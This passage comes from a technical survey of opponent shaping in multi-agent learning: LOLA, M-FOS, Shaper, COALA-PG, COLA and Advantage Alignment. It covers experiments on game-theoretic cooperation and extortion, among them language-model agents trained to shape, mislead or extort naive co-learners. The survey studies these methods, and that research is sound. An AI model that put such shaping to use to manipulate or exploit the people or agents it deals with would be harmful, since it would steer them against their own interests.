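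Practical systems plan more like agents that look only a fixed number of steps ahead and rely on their self-prediction for the rest. The proof that these agents converge needs an extra condition on how good the self-prediction is after unusual actions. Nobody has proved that this condition holds for any useful set of universes, and Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for the standard prior over programs. The proof for agents that look further and further ahead does not need this condition.

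### Policies that take the co-player's policy as input

If agents can show each other their current policies before acting, neither has to infer the other's. Lin and colleagues point out that this removes both the problem of estimating a policy that keeps changing and the endless chain of mutual predictions.

Game theorists have studied this idea as program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code. Suppose both players in a one-round prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both get 3. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. A causal decision theorist has no objection to cooperation here, because changing one program causes the other to act differently. One extra space in either program's text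 would end the cooperation. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two FairBots find this proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. However, no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do.

Neural networks are poorly suited to taking each other's parameters as input. A policy network may have millions of parameters, and a second network that takes all of them as input must be larger still. For the first network to take the second's parameters as input, it would have to be larger again. Many different lists of parameters also produce the same behaviour. For example, the ten units of a hidden layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the policy.

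Lin and colleagues therefore represent policies as ordinary source code. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads the co-player's program and writes a program to respond to it. The system runs the new program, collects error messages and the rewards from several episodes, and uses this feedback to revise the model's instructions. After several revisions, the agents swap roles. At the end, the system keeps the pair of programs with the highest total reward.

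The agents quickly reached the best outcome in three coordination games with shared payoffs, including the climbing game, where both got 11. In the fourth, harder task, two agents had to move around a grid and pick up each item of food together, as quickly as possible. Some episodes came close to the best known total of about 0.554, but the average fluctuated widely and fell in the later stages. The system kept the programs from the 16th step. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not yet stable.

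These experiments do not fully test program equilibrium. The language model reads the co-player's program only while writing a response, and the finished programs do not read each other during play. The procedure is therefore a series of best responses to policies that stay fixed for one turn. In all four tasks the agents had the same goal, so neither had a reason to hide its program or show a false one. Lin and colleagues did not run the method on the prisoner's dilemma, where a program that reads its co-player's program can sustain cooperation that ordinary policies cannot.

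## Choosing a policy by influencing how another agent learns

The prediction methods try to find out how the co-player behaves. If the co-player is learning, the agent can also influence that behaviour, because what the co-player does later depends on the rewards it earns now, and those depend on the agent. The agent can therefore treat the co-player's next policy as a function of its own and choose behaviour that teaches the co-player something useful. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the "opponent" is a partner. An agent is learning-aware if its objective accounts for its co-players' learning.

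### Looking one update ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, turned this idea into a gradient rule called LOLA. Let θ1 be the parameters of the agent's policy and θ2 those of its co-player's. A naive learner follows the gradient of J^1(θ1, θ2). A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner about to take the step

Δθ2 = η ∂J^2/∂θ2,

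and it maximises its own return after that step:

J^1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2(θ1)).

The step depends on θ1 because the co-player's return does. If the step is small, the new objective is approximately J^1(θ1, θ2) + Δθ2 × ∂J^1/∂θ2. With one parameter per player, its derivative with respect to θ1 is the sum of these terms:

| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∂J^1/∂θ1 | The effect of the agent's policy if the co-player stays fixed |
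| Shaping | η (∂J^1/∂θ2)(∂²J^2/∂θ1∂θ2) | The agent's influence on the co-player's step |
| Prediction | η (∂J^2/∂θ2)(∂²J^1/∂θ1∂θ2) | The best adjustment to the step, taking the step as given |

The shaping term multiplies the agent's gain from a change in the co-player's policy by the agent's ability to cause that change. LOLA uses the naive and shaping terms but drops the prediction term, which is the only term an agent would add to the naive one if it predicted the co-player's learning without trying to influence it.

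*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) shows that the same kind of shaping term exists whenever the co-player has an internal state that it updates by a differentiable rule. This state is the co-player's parameters in LOLA and the co-player's beliefs in the paper's method. The beliefs have fewer dimensions than the parameters and a known update formula.

### Shaping in the teaching game

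The teaching game of Shoham and colleagues, in which Down is dominant for the agent but always playing Up pays better in the long run, shows what the shaping term does. Let p be the probability that the agent plays Up and q the probability that its co-player plays Right. Their expected payoffs are

J^1 = 2 − p + 2q,
J^2 = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

The naive term is −1 for every p and q, so a naive agent always lowers p. The prediction term is zero because the slope of J^1 in p does not depend on q, so the agent would still move towards Down even with a perfect forecast of the co-player's next step. The shaping term is η × 2 × 3 = 6η, where η is the co-player's step size. The agent gains 2 per unit of q, and the slope of the co-player's payoff in q, 3p − 1, rises by 3 per unit of p. The total slope is −1 + 6η, so a LOLA agent raises p if η is above 1/6.

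If η is only 0.1, the slope is −0.4 and the LOLA agent moves towards Down, as a naive learner would. An agent that looked k steps ahead would have a slope of −1 + 6kη, so two steps would be enough to make the slope positive and teaching worthwhile.

However, the agent doesn't have to be generous to teach the co-player. The co-player moves towards Right whenever p is above 1/3, and the agent earns more the closer p is to that threshold. The table gives the payoffs after the co-player has learned to always play Right.

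| Agent's p | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Steps to learn Right from q = 0, with η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.34 | 3.66 | 0.68 | 500 |

As p approaches 1/3, the agent's payoff approaches 3.67 and the co-player's approaches 0.67. Two naive learners would end up at Down and Left, where the agent gets 2 and the co-player gets 1. So the agent can use its influence to make both players better off, or to take more for itself and leave the co-player worse off than under naive learning. Right is still the co-player's best response in the second case, since when p is 0.34, Right earns it 0.68 and Left would earn it 0.66.

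A patient agent can avoid the slow learning in the last row by always playing Up for five steps and then cutting p to 0.34, because q stays at 1 as long as p is above 1/3. Even an agent that looks only one step ahead can end up exploiting its co-player if η is above 1/6 and its forecast accounts for the upper limit on q. Once q is 1, a higher p can't increase it, so the agent lowers p to about 1/3.

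### What LOLA needs and what it achieved

To compute the shaping term, the agent must know the co-player's parameters, learning rule and step size, and how the co-player's return depends on both policies. Foerster and colleagues derived a version that estimates the derivatives from sampled play, but it still uses the co-player's rewards. If the agent can't see the co-player's parameters, it can fit a model to the co-player's observed actions and use the model's parameters instead.

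Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, and if only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Two naive learners averaged −1.98, which means they almost always both defected. When a LOLA agent faced a naive learner, both did better than this, with −1.28 for the LOLA agent and −1.54 for the naive learner. Two LOLA agents averaged −1.06 each, and their policies matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive pairs. When gradients were estimated from samples, the LOLA pairs' average fell to −1.17.

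LOLA also stabilised learning in matching pennies. In the earlier notation, where x and y measure each side's distance from a fair coin and the agent's payoff is xy, the shaping term is −ηx, which pulls the agent back towards a fair coin just as a small bonus for randomising does. Intuitively, an agent that leans further towards heads to exploit its co-player also teaches the co-player to play tails. Two gradient learners circle without drifting outwards if one of them adds this term, with η equal to the step size both use. If both add it, they spiral inwards, as they did with the bonus. In Foerster and colleagues' version, where policies could also respond to the previous round, LOLA pairs matched the equilibrium 98.8% of the time, while naive pairs never did.

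The hardest test in the LOLA paper was the Coin Game, in which two agents with neural-network policies move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were of their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour.

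### A game whose moves are policies

LOLA looks only a short way ahead, but the benefits of teaching can take many updates to arrive, as in the teaching game. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces M-FOS, a method that treats the co-player's entire training run as a game, called the meta-game.

One step of the meta-game is a whole episode of the original game. The state is all the players' current policy parameters, the agent's move is its policy for the next episode, and its reward is the return from that episode. The co-players' learning rules determine how the state changes. If those rules are fixed, the agent is again the only decision maker, even though the co-players' policies keep changing. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) formulates the meta-game as an ordinary Markov decision process in which the agent sees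 every player's parameters. If the agent sees only the players' behaviour, the problem is partially observable.

Even in a small game, two policies with five probabilities each make a state of ten numbers, and dividing each number into ten levels would give ten billion states. M-FOS therefore trains a neural network, the meta-policy, to choose the agent's next policy. In the matrix games, each training run starts with random policies. The players then go through 100 rounds of play and updating, with the co-player following its own learning rule and the agent following the meta-policy. At the end, a standard method such as PPO adjusts the meta-policy to increase the total return. This requires no derivatives of the co-player's learning rule. Kim and colleagues' earlier method also plans over several of the co-player's updates, but it chooses only the agent's starting policy, and the agent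 then follows its own gradient.

Lu and colleagues compared these approaches in the same version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a naive learner as the co-player.

| Agent | Agent's average reward | Naive co-player's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| Learned starting policy, as in Kim and colleagues' method | −1.25 | −1.28 |
| M-FOS | −0.51 | −2.14 |

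The M-FOS agent plays tit-for-tat until its co-player has learned to cooperate. It then switches repeatedly between defecting and cooperating just enough to keep the co-player from giving up on cooperation. The co-player could have guaranteed itself −2 by always defecting. It gets less because it changes its policy gradually, and the agent switches again before the co-player has adapted.

Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a co-player without this weakness, which sees the agent's next policy and computes a best response to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a policy close to the extortion strategies that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. An extortion strategy makes cooperation the co-player's best reply but keeps the larger share of the gains. Here is an example for this report's usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, without discounting:

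| Outcome of the last round | Probability that the extorting agent cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the agent cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the co-player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If the co-player always defects, both average 1 per round. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the agent averages 3.73. The agent then gains 2.73 over mutual defection, three times the co-player's gain of 0.91. This ratio is the same whatever the co-player does, so the co-player can raise its own payoff only by raising the agent's by three times as much.

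The results also depend on how the meta-policy is trained. Lu and colleagues used both PPO and a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks, and reported the better result in each case. Against a naive learner, M-FOS scored −0.51 with PPO and −0.745 with the genetic algorithm. Against LOLA, the genetic algorithm did better, exploiting LOLA with −0.73 for M-FOS and −2.09 for LOLA, while PPO led to near-cooperation at −1.03 and −1.02.

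### Memory within and between episodes

M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to direct the first between episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) replaces both with a single recurrent network called Shaper. Its memory carries over between episodes and resets only when a new co-player arrives, so it can store both what happened earlier in an episode, which a policy such as tit-for-tat requires, and how the co-player has changed between episodes.

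A shaper without such memory can still influence a learner. The Good Shepherd, an earlier method, keeps one policy for the co-player's whole training run, like holding p at 0.34 in the teaching game. But in matching pennies it averaged 0 against a naive learner, because a co-player can learn to beat any fixed policy that doesn't choose heads and tails with equal probability. Shaper averaged 0.9 by changing its play each time the co-player adapted. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Shaper averaged −0.1 and its naive co-player −2.8, close to the most lopsided result possible.

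In a more complex game, shaping helped both sides. The agents moved around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and when they met, the mix each had collected set its probability of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode. When Shaper replaced one of them, it earned 22.44 and the remaining naive learner earned 21.49. Early in the co-player's training, Shaper collected most of the defect coins, leaving mainly cooperate coins for the co-player, which earned rewards while holding them and learned to collect more. M-FOS earned 15.49, less than Shaper, though its co-player earned 23.88, slightly more than Shaper's co-player.

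Khan and colleagues also found a problem with the Coin Game as a test of shaping. A fully trained agent can take all the coins before a new learner reaches them, so the learner never learns anything. The Good Shepherd scored 5.44 in this game, more than Shaper's 4.63, because the positions of agents and coins often reveal who has just defected, so no memory is needed. High scores against beginners in the Coin Game may therefore reflect skill at collecting coins rather than at influencing what others learn.

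### Giving actions credit for what they teach

Shaper's network learns by evolution strategies, which try random changes to its parameters and favour those that raise the total return. A policy gradient usually makes better use of the data because it credits individual actions with the rewards that follow, but this credit is easy to get wrong in the meta-game. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) derive a correct policy gradient for the meta-game, called COALA-PG, in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*.

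The difficulty is that practical learners don't update after a single episode. They play a batch of B episodes in parallel, average what they have learned, and then change their policy for all of the next batch. An action in one episode can therefore affect

- later rewards in the same episode, and
- rewards in all B parallel episodes after the co-player's next update.

COALA-PG gives the action credit for both. Its gradient is the expected value of

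Σ ∇ log π(a|h) × (1/B) × [the remaining rewards of this episode + the rewards of all B parallel episodes after it],

where the sum runs over every action a in every parallel episode, h is everything the agent has observed in its own sequence of episodes, and ∇ log π(a|h) is the change in parameters that makes a more likely after h.

For example, suppose B is 16, and one extra act of cooperation in each of the 16 episodes would lower the agent's reward by 1 per episode but raise it by 3 in each episode of the next batch. Cooperating in just one episode lowers the agent's reward by 1 and has about a sixteenth of the effect on the co-player's update. It adds 3/16 to the reward in each of the 16 episodes of the next batch, or 3 in total, so it is worthwhile. With an ordinary policy gradient, which follows each sequence of episodes separately, only 3/16 of that gain would be counted against the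 loss of 1, and the agent would learn to defect.

According to Meulemans and colleagues, the published code for M-FOS has the same imbalance. It averages later rewards over the batch, which reduces noise, but gives the current episode's rewards full weight, so it also compares 1 with 3/16. COALA-PG compares 1/16 with 3/16. The imbalance did not matter in Lu and colleagues' matrix games, where they calculated returns exactly instead of sampling batches of episodes.

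Meulemans and colleagues trained the same recurrent network with each rule to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against naive learners over 20 episodes of ten rounds each. With COALA-PG, the agent defected little at first and exploited its co-player towards the end. With the M-FOS rule, it defected from the beginning and earned considerably less. The ordinary policy gradient performed the same as the M-FOS rule, as the example above suggests.

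A similar advantage appeared in CleanUp-lite, a game in which apples grow faster when agents clean a polluted river. Agents can also "zap" each other, which freezes the victim for five steps. COALA-PG agents shaped naive co-players to zap less and to do more than their share of the cleaning. The naive learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained by the other methods, because the cleaner river produced more apples.

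### Shaping language models

These methods also work on language models that keep learning from their interactions. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used two copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model from Google. Each copy chose its action by producing a single token, such as C or D. One copy, the naive learner, saw the rules and the result of the last round, and PPO updated it after each episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. It updated only after every five episodes, so the naive learner updated several times before each of the shaper's updates.

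After training, each pair played 100 games. The table gives average rewards per round. The games' payoffs differ from those used elsewhere in this report.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
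| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed reward for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Chicken, naive pairs settled on one driver swerving and the other going straight, and either driver could end up in either role. The shaper always got the better role. In Stag Hunt, 90% of naive pairs ended up hunting hares, while every pair with a shaper hunted the stag. The cooperation in the last row is weaker evidence that shaping helps, because Garcia Segura and colleagues had changed the shaper's payoffs to make it prefer mutual cooperation to exploitation.

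The shaper did about as well against co-players that started out cooperating 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. Giving a naive learner a summary of the episode so far did not produce the same effect, so extra information alone can't explain the results. But in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies, the co-players learned policies far from best responses. Always defecting would have earned them at least 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, and choosing by a fair coin flip would have averaged 0 in matching pennies. These two results show how far a shaper can mislead this learner, and one that explored more might have avoided being misled. The experiments also used only one small model, and the players did not talk to each other.

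A shaping method does not have to produce an exploitative policy. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a larger model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with Advantage Alignment, which uses estimates of how much the co-player values its actions to shape the co-player's learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with an agent that always cooperates, and defected against one that always defects. Because the always-cooperating and always-defecting agents had fixed policies, the tests against them show what kind of policy the method produced but not whether it can change a learner's behaviour.

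### What a shaper has to assume

The policy a LOLA agent learns depends on its assumption about how the co-player learns. Suppose that in the teaching game the agent assumes its co-player learns with a step size of 0.3, but the co-player always plays Left and never learns. The agent raises p to 1 and gets 1 in every round, although playing Down would have given it 2. Meulemans and colleagues note that differentiating through the co-player's update gives detailed information if the agent's model of the co-player is accurate, but can do harm if it isn't.

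M-FOS, Shaper and COALA-PG need no formula for the co-player's learning rule, but they must train against co-players that use it. Memory lets them adjust to some variation in how a co-player learns. When Khan and colleagues' naive learner stopped learning after two episodes, Shaper adapted and averaged −0.8 in the prisoner's dilemma, while a version that kept no memory between episodes averaged −1.25. Memory does not guarantee success against a kind of learner that was missing from training.

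The shaper also needs a lot of practice, because it learns more slowly than its co-player. It keeps its own parameters fixed while the co-player makes a series of updates, then adjusts them and starts again with a new co-player. In the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues used 3,000 training iterations with 128 co-players each, for a total of 384,000 complete learning runs and about 1.2 billion rounds of play. A company could not restart a competitor's trading program that many times, so it would have to simulate the competitor, which would again require assuming a learning rule.

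Some newer methods move this slow learning to an earlier stage. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to act as the agent's learning rule. After each match, the network uses how often each situation occurred, what both players did there and what the agent earned to adjust the agent's policy. Once trained, the network stays fixed, and the agent starts from a random policy and learns alongside its co-player without access to that player's parameters, rewards or learning rule. The method, DUOS, had the best average score in a tournament of five games against established shaping methods. Its initial training still relied on simulated co-players, of which 40% were copies of itself, 40% were naive learners and 20% were near-constant cooperators or defectors. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player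 inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) avoids the explicit division into fast and slow learners by training agents whose memory lets them adapt within an episode.

Noise is another obstacle. To estimate LOLA's shaping term from samples, the agent multiplies the co-player's rewards by two random quantities, one for each player's actions, so the estimates vary widely. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 episodes. Differentiating through many updates to look further ahead makes the problem worse, because small errors grow with each update. Lu and colleagues point out that Kim and colleagues' method reached only seven updates in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 100 for M-FOS. An agent that avoids these derivatives still has to detect the effect of one early action among the rewards of many later episodes.

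The meta-game is a single-agent problem only if the co-players' learning rules stay fixed. If a co-player also adjusts how it learns in order to influence the agent, the meta-game changes during training, just as the original game did for a naive learner.

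## What happens when every agent tries to influence the others

A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner. If the co-player is another LOLA agent, each is wrong about the other, and the mistake can hurt both. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, examine a game in which the agent chooses a number x and its co-player a number y, with returns

J^1 = 2x − (x + y)²,
J^2 = 2y − (x + y)².

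For example, two factories on the same lake each profit from their own discharge, but the total discharge harms both. If both are naive learners, they stop adjusting their discharges when the total, x + y, reaches 1. If their shares are equal, each gets a return of 0.

Now suppose that both agents maximise LOLA's full objective, which is their return after the other's next naive step, with a step size η of 0.1. The agent that controls x calculates that if it raises x by 1, a naive co-player will lower y by 0.2. Raising x therefore looks worthwhile even when the total is already 1. The co-player makes the same calculation about y, so both numbers rise until they total about 1.31, where each agent gets −0.41. Willi and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself.

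### Consistent expectations

An agent could instead assume that its co-player is a LOLA agent. This is second-order LOLA, and its assumption is wrong if the co-player also uses second-order LOLA. Higher orders do not always help. In the lake game with η = 1 and a total of 1, a naive learner stays where it is, a LOLA agent takes a step of 4, a second-order agent a step of 12 and a third-order agent a step of 28. The steps keep growing with the order and do not converge.

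Willi and colleagues therefore state directly what a correct pair of updates would have to satisfy. Let f1 and f2 be the two agents' updates, each a function of both agents' current parameters θ1 and θ2. They are consistent if, for all parameters,

f1(θ1, θ2) = η ∇₁ J^1(θ1, θ2 + f2(θ1, θ2)),
f2(θ1, θ2) = η ∇₂ J^2(θ1 + f1(θ1, θ2), θ2).

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the gradients with respect to θ1 and θ2. The gradient in the first line includes the effect of θ1 on f2, so the agent still accounts for its influence. But the agent now correctly forecasts the step its co-player takes. If the higher orders of LOLA converge, their limit satisfies this condition under mild assumptions.

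COLA (Consistent LOLA) represents f1 and f2 as neural networks and trains them to shrink the difference between the two sides of each equation at randomly chosen parameters. It then uses the trained networks to update the agents' policies. In matching pennies without boundaries, LOLA diverges when η is above 1, but every consistent pair of linear updates converges for any η.

Letcher had suggested that LOLA's inconsistency might cause its failure in the lake game. Willi and colleagues disprove this by showing that consistent agents can also leave the points where naive learners would settle. With η = 0.1, the limit of higher-order LOLA is a total of 1.17, where each agent gets −0.20. This is better than −0.41 but worse than the 0 that two naive learners get. Each agent now forecasts the other correctly but still gains by pushing the other down a little.

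COLA did better in games that reward a firm response. In one version of the ultimatum game, the first player has $10 and offers either $5 or $2 to the second, who may reject the $2 offer and leave both with nothing. At high values of η, COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the fair split, but at low values every method reached the unfair one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the methods defected at low η, but at high η COLA came close to the best total payoff with a noisy policy similar to tit-for-tat. However, its networks satisfied the consistency condition much less accurately in this game than in the others, so consistency may not explain the cooperation. COLA also needs both agents' parameters and payoffs, and Willi and colleagues tested it only on small two-player games.

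### Anticipation without influence

Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025), in *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also make the agents anticipate each other's updates, but to a chosen depth K and without trying to influence them. The update at level k is

θ^i(k) = θ^i + η ∇ J^i(θ^i, θ^-i(k − 1)),

where θ^-i(0) stands for the co-players' current parameters. Level 1 is ordinary gradient ascent. At level 2, each agent responds to the policies that its co-players would have after their level-1 updates, and so on up to K. Every level starts again from the agent's current parameters, so the final update is still a single step. The gradient treats the anticipated policies as fixed, which leaves out LOLA's shaping term.

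Two levels are enough to reverse the spiral in matching pennies. With x and y measuring each side's distance from a fair coin as before, the level-2 updates are

new x = x + η(y − ηx),
new y = y − η(x + ηy),

and they multiply the squared distance from equilibrium by (1 − η²)² + η². For η = 0.1 this is 0.9901, the same inward pull as the small bonus for randomising produced earlier. In the lake game, agents at a total of 1 anticipate no change and stay there. But anticipation gives no reason to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is better whatever the forecast.

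Reddi and colleagues prove that the levels converge if η is below 1/(L(n − 1)), where n is the number of agents and L limits how fast an agent's gradient can change with the others' parameters. The guarantee therefore requires smaller steps for larger groups. Under further conditions, agents near an equilibrium approach it.

In practice, the method helped teams with a common reward. Reddi and colleagues added a second level to MAPPO, which then matched or beat all the other methods on 9 of 11 StarCraft-style maps. They also added one to FACMAC, another method with centralised training. On two notoriously hard maps from the original StarCraft benchmark, the modified FACMAC was the only method to win more than 5% of its games. Most of the benefit came from the second level, while computing time grew roughly in proportion to K. These teams had no conflict of interest, and Reddi and colleagues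 leave competitive settings to later work.

### From extortion to cooperation

Neither method explains why self-interested agents that try to shape each other should cooperate, as pairs of LOLA agents did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues, who derived COALA-PG, looked for the reason in a version of that game where each agent has five probabilities of cooperating and the returns can be calculated exactly.

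The first experiment paired a learning-aware agent with a naive learner. The learning-aware agent developed an extortion policy, even when it started by always defecting.

They then let two agents with extortion policies train against each other, and both became cooperative. The example extortion policy from the previous section shows how this change starts. Two agents that use it end up defecting forever for 1 each, since neither cooperates after a round of mutual defection. Either could raise its average to 1.91 by always cooperating. Unlike a naive learner, the other agent does not update its policy between the episodes of a training run, so refusing to cooperate cannot change that policy during the run, and each agent gains by cooperating more. This argument explains only why the agents start moving toward cooperation. The evidence that they end in full cooperation comes from the experiments.

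Learning-aware agents that trained only with each other from random policies did not escape mutual defection. No agent in such a group visibly learns during a run, so an agent gets no evidence that reciprocating would make a defector change. When the group also contained naive learners, the learning-aware agents cooperated. Constant mutual defection is not an equilibrium in the mixed group, because an agent can do better by extorting the naive learners. This led the agents away from defection, and meeting other extorters then led them towards cooperation.

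Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA the same way. A LOLA agent simulates its co-player taking one or more naive learning steps from the co-player's actual policy. After a few steps, the simulated learner still resembles the real co-player, which is itself trying to extort, so both pressures act on the agent. After many steps, the simulated learner has moved far from the real co-player, and only the incentive to extort remains.

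If this explanation is right, pairs of LOLA agents that earned little when they looked 20 steps ahead were extorting each other, not simply defecting. To test this, Meulemans and colleagues froze one of these policies and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner came to cooperate on unfair terms. Adding back a plain gradient, which responds to the real co-player's current policy, improved the results of LOLA pairs that looked many steps ahead.

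Training in a mixed group also led recurrent networks trained with COALA-PG to cooperate with each other. These agents had to work out from play whom they faced. They extorted naive learners, and they failed to cooperate with each other when the group had no naive learners. In CleanUp-lite, learning-aware agents from a mixed group shared the cleaning more fairly and zapped each other less than agents trained by other methods.

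Other researchers have not yet confirmed the result for networks. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG from its description because no code was available. Their version learned to exploit naive learners even faster than the original, but training it in mixed groups did not produce the reported cooperation. A missing detail of the method may explain this failure. The failure does not affect the exact calculations for the small game, but it suggests that the outcome is sensitive to how the agents train.

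### Learners that adapt within a game

When naive learners are used as training partners, a designer has to decide which agents learn quickly and which learn slowly. Weis and colleagues argue that this division is unnecessary because an agent with memory can do both. It adapts to its co-player during an episode, as a naive learner does between episodes, while its parameters change slowly over many episodes. Other agents can extort it because it adapts quickly, and the slow parameter changes let it learn to extort them.

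They tested this in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. In each round, both agents received 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected. If only one defected, it received 2 and the other received −1. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy with five random probabilities of cooperating. It had to infer from play which kind of co-player it faced.

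Weis and colleagues trained some agents with A2C, a standard policy gradient method, and others with Predictive Policy Improvement, a practical relative of the embedded agents described earlier. The second algorithm uses a network that predicts actions, observations and rewards to simulate the next 15 rounds, then shifts the agent's choices towards actions that do well in the simulation. Across 10 repetitions with different random seeds, agents of both types learned to cooperate with each other.

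Two changes to the training each led to mutual defection:

- The agents no longer met the random fixed policies and trained only with another learning agent.
- The agents learned at the start of each episode whom they faced, including the exact probabilities of a fixed policy.

The second result is more informative because the agents still met the same variety of partners. An agent that knows its co-player in advance has no need to adapt during the episode, and a co-player that does not adapt cannot be extorted. The first result is harder to interpret for Predictive Policy Improvement, because Weis and colleagues also changed the algorithm's starting data in that test. It normally starts with 200,000 recorded games between random fixed policies, which they replaced with random actions. For A2C they removed only the fixed policies, and the agents still defected.

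They also reproduced the proposed sequence one step at a time. An agent that trained only against fixed policies learned to find the best response to each within an episode. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new one learned to extort it. When two extorters then trained together, they moved towards cooperation, first within episodes and later in their parameters. With A2C this last step was unreliable, and some pairs that had begun to cooperate fell back to defection.

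The fixed number of rounds is another reason for caution. When players know which round is last, defecting is best in that round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. A stronger learner might learn to defect near the end, and cooperation could then break down in earlier rounds too.

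### Naive training makes language models greedy

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can remove language models' tendency to cooperate, even though they begin with far more knowledge of social behaviour than these networks. The experiments used models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In each run, copies of a model played against each other, and each side learned to raise its own return with a policy gradient method that does not account for the other's learning.

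The models played three games. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the two actions neutrally labeled A and B. In the second, Split No-Comm, two agents simultaneously claim shares of hats, books and balls, which they value differently. In the third, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. Each agent sends one message before they make their claims.

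If the two claims exceed the supply, the agents divide the coins in proportion to what they claimed. Two agents that always claim all ten coins therefore get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they tell each other their hands and leave every coin to the agent that values it more, they get 100 and 0, or 50 on average. The hands change from round to round, so both can benefit if each trusts the other to give up the coins next time.

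Every model family ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models at first earned more than the payoff for mutual defection, but they lost this advantage as they trained. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents revealed their hands honestly but still claimed all the coins.

### Advantage Alignment

The remedy in the same study changes the number that tells a policy gradient method how strongly to encourage each action. This number is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the return is than the agent's average from that situation. If A^1 and A^2 are the advantages of the two agents' joint action for the agent and its co-player, Advantage Alignment replaces A^1 at step t with

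A^1_t + βγ × (Σ γ^(t−k) A^1_k) × A^2_t,

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k, and β sets the strength of the new term.

The sum is positive if recent events have gone better than expected for the agent, and the new term then encourages actions that benefit the co-player. If the sum is negative, the term discourages them. Suppose that β is 1, γ is 0.9, and an action lowers the agent's return by 1 but raises the co-player's by 3. If the sum is 2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 4.4, so the agent learns to take the action. If the sum is −2, the modified advantage is −6.4, so the agent learns to avoid it.

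The formula comes from a model in which the co-player favours actions it expects to be valuable. When the agent rewards the co-player after events that were good for the agent, the co-player attaches more value to causing such events again.

The study trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct this way and also used earlier versions of the agent as opponents. The table shows the average reward per round when both agents were trained with the same method or followed the same fixed rule.

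| Game | Two greedy agents | Two Advantage Alignment agents | Best average for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.0 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 109.8 | about 128 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up little to greedy agents. In Trust-and-Split, they earned 26.2 against a greedy agent's 30.0, while agents trained to maximise the sum of both rewards earned only 17.5 against the greedy agent's 50.6. But the Advantage Alignment agents also took advantage of these cooperative agents, earning 44.9 to their partner's 37.1.

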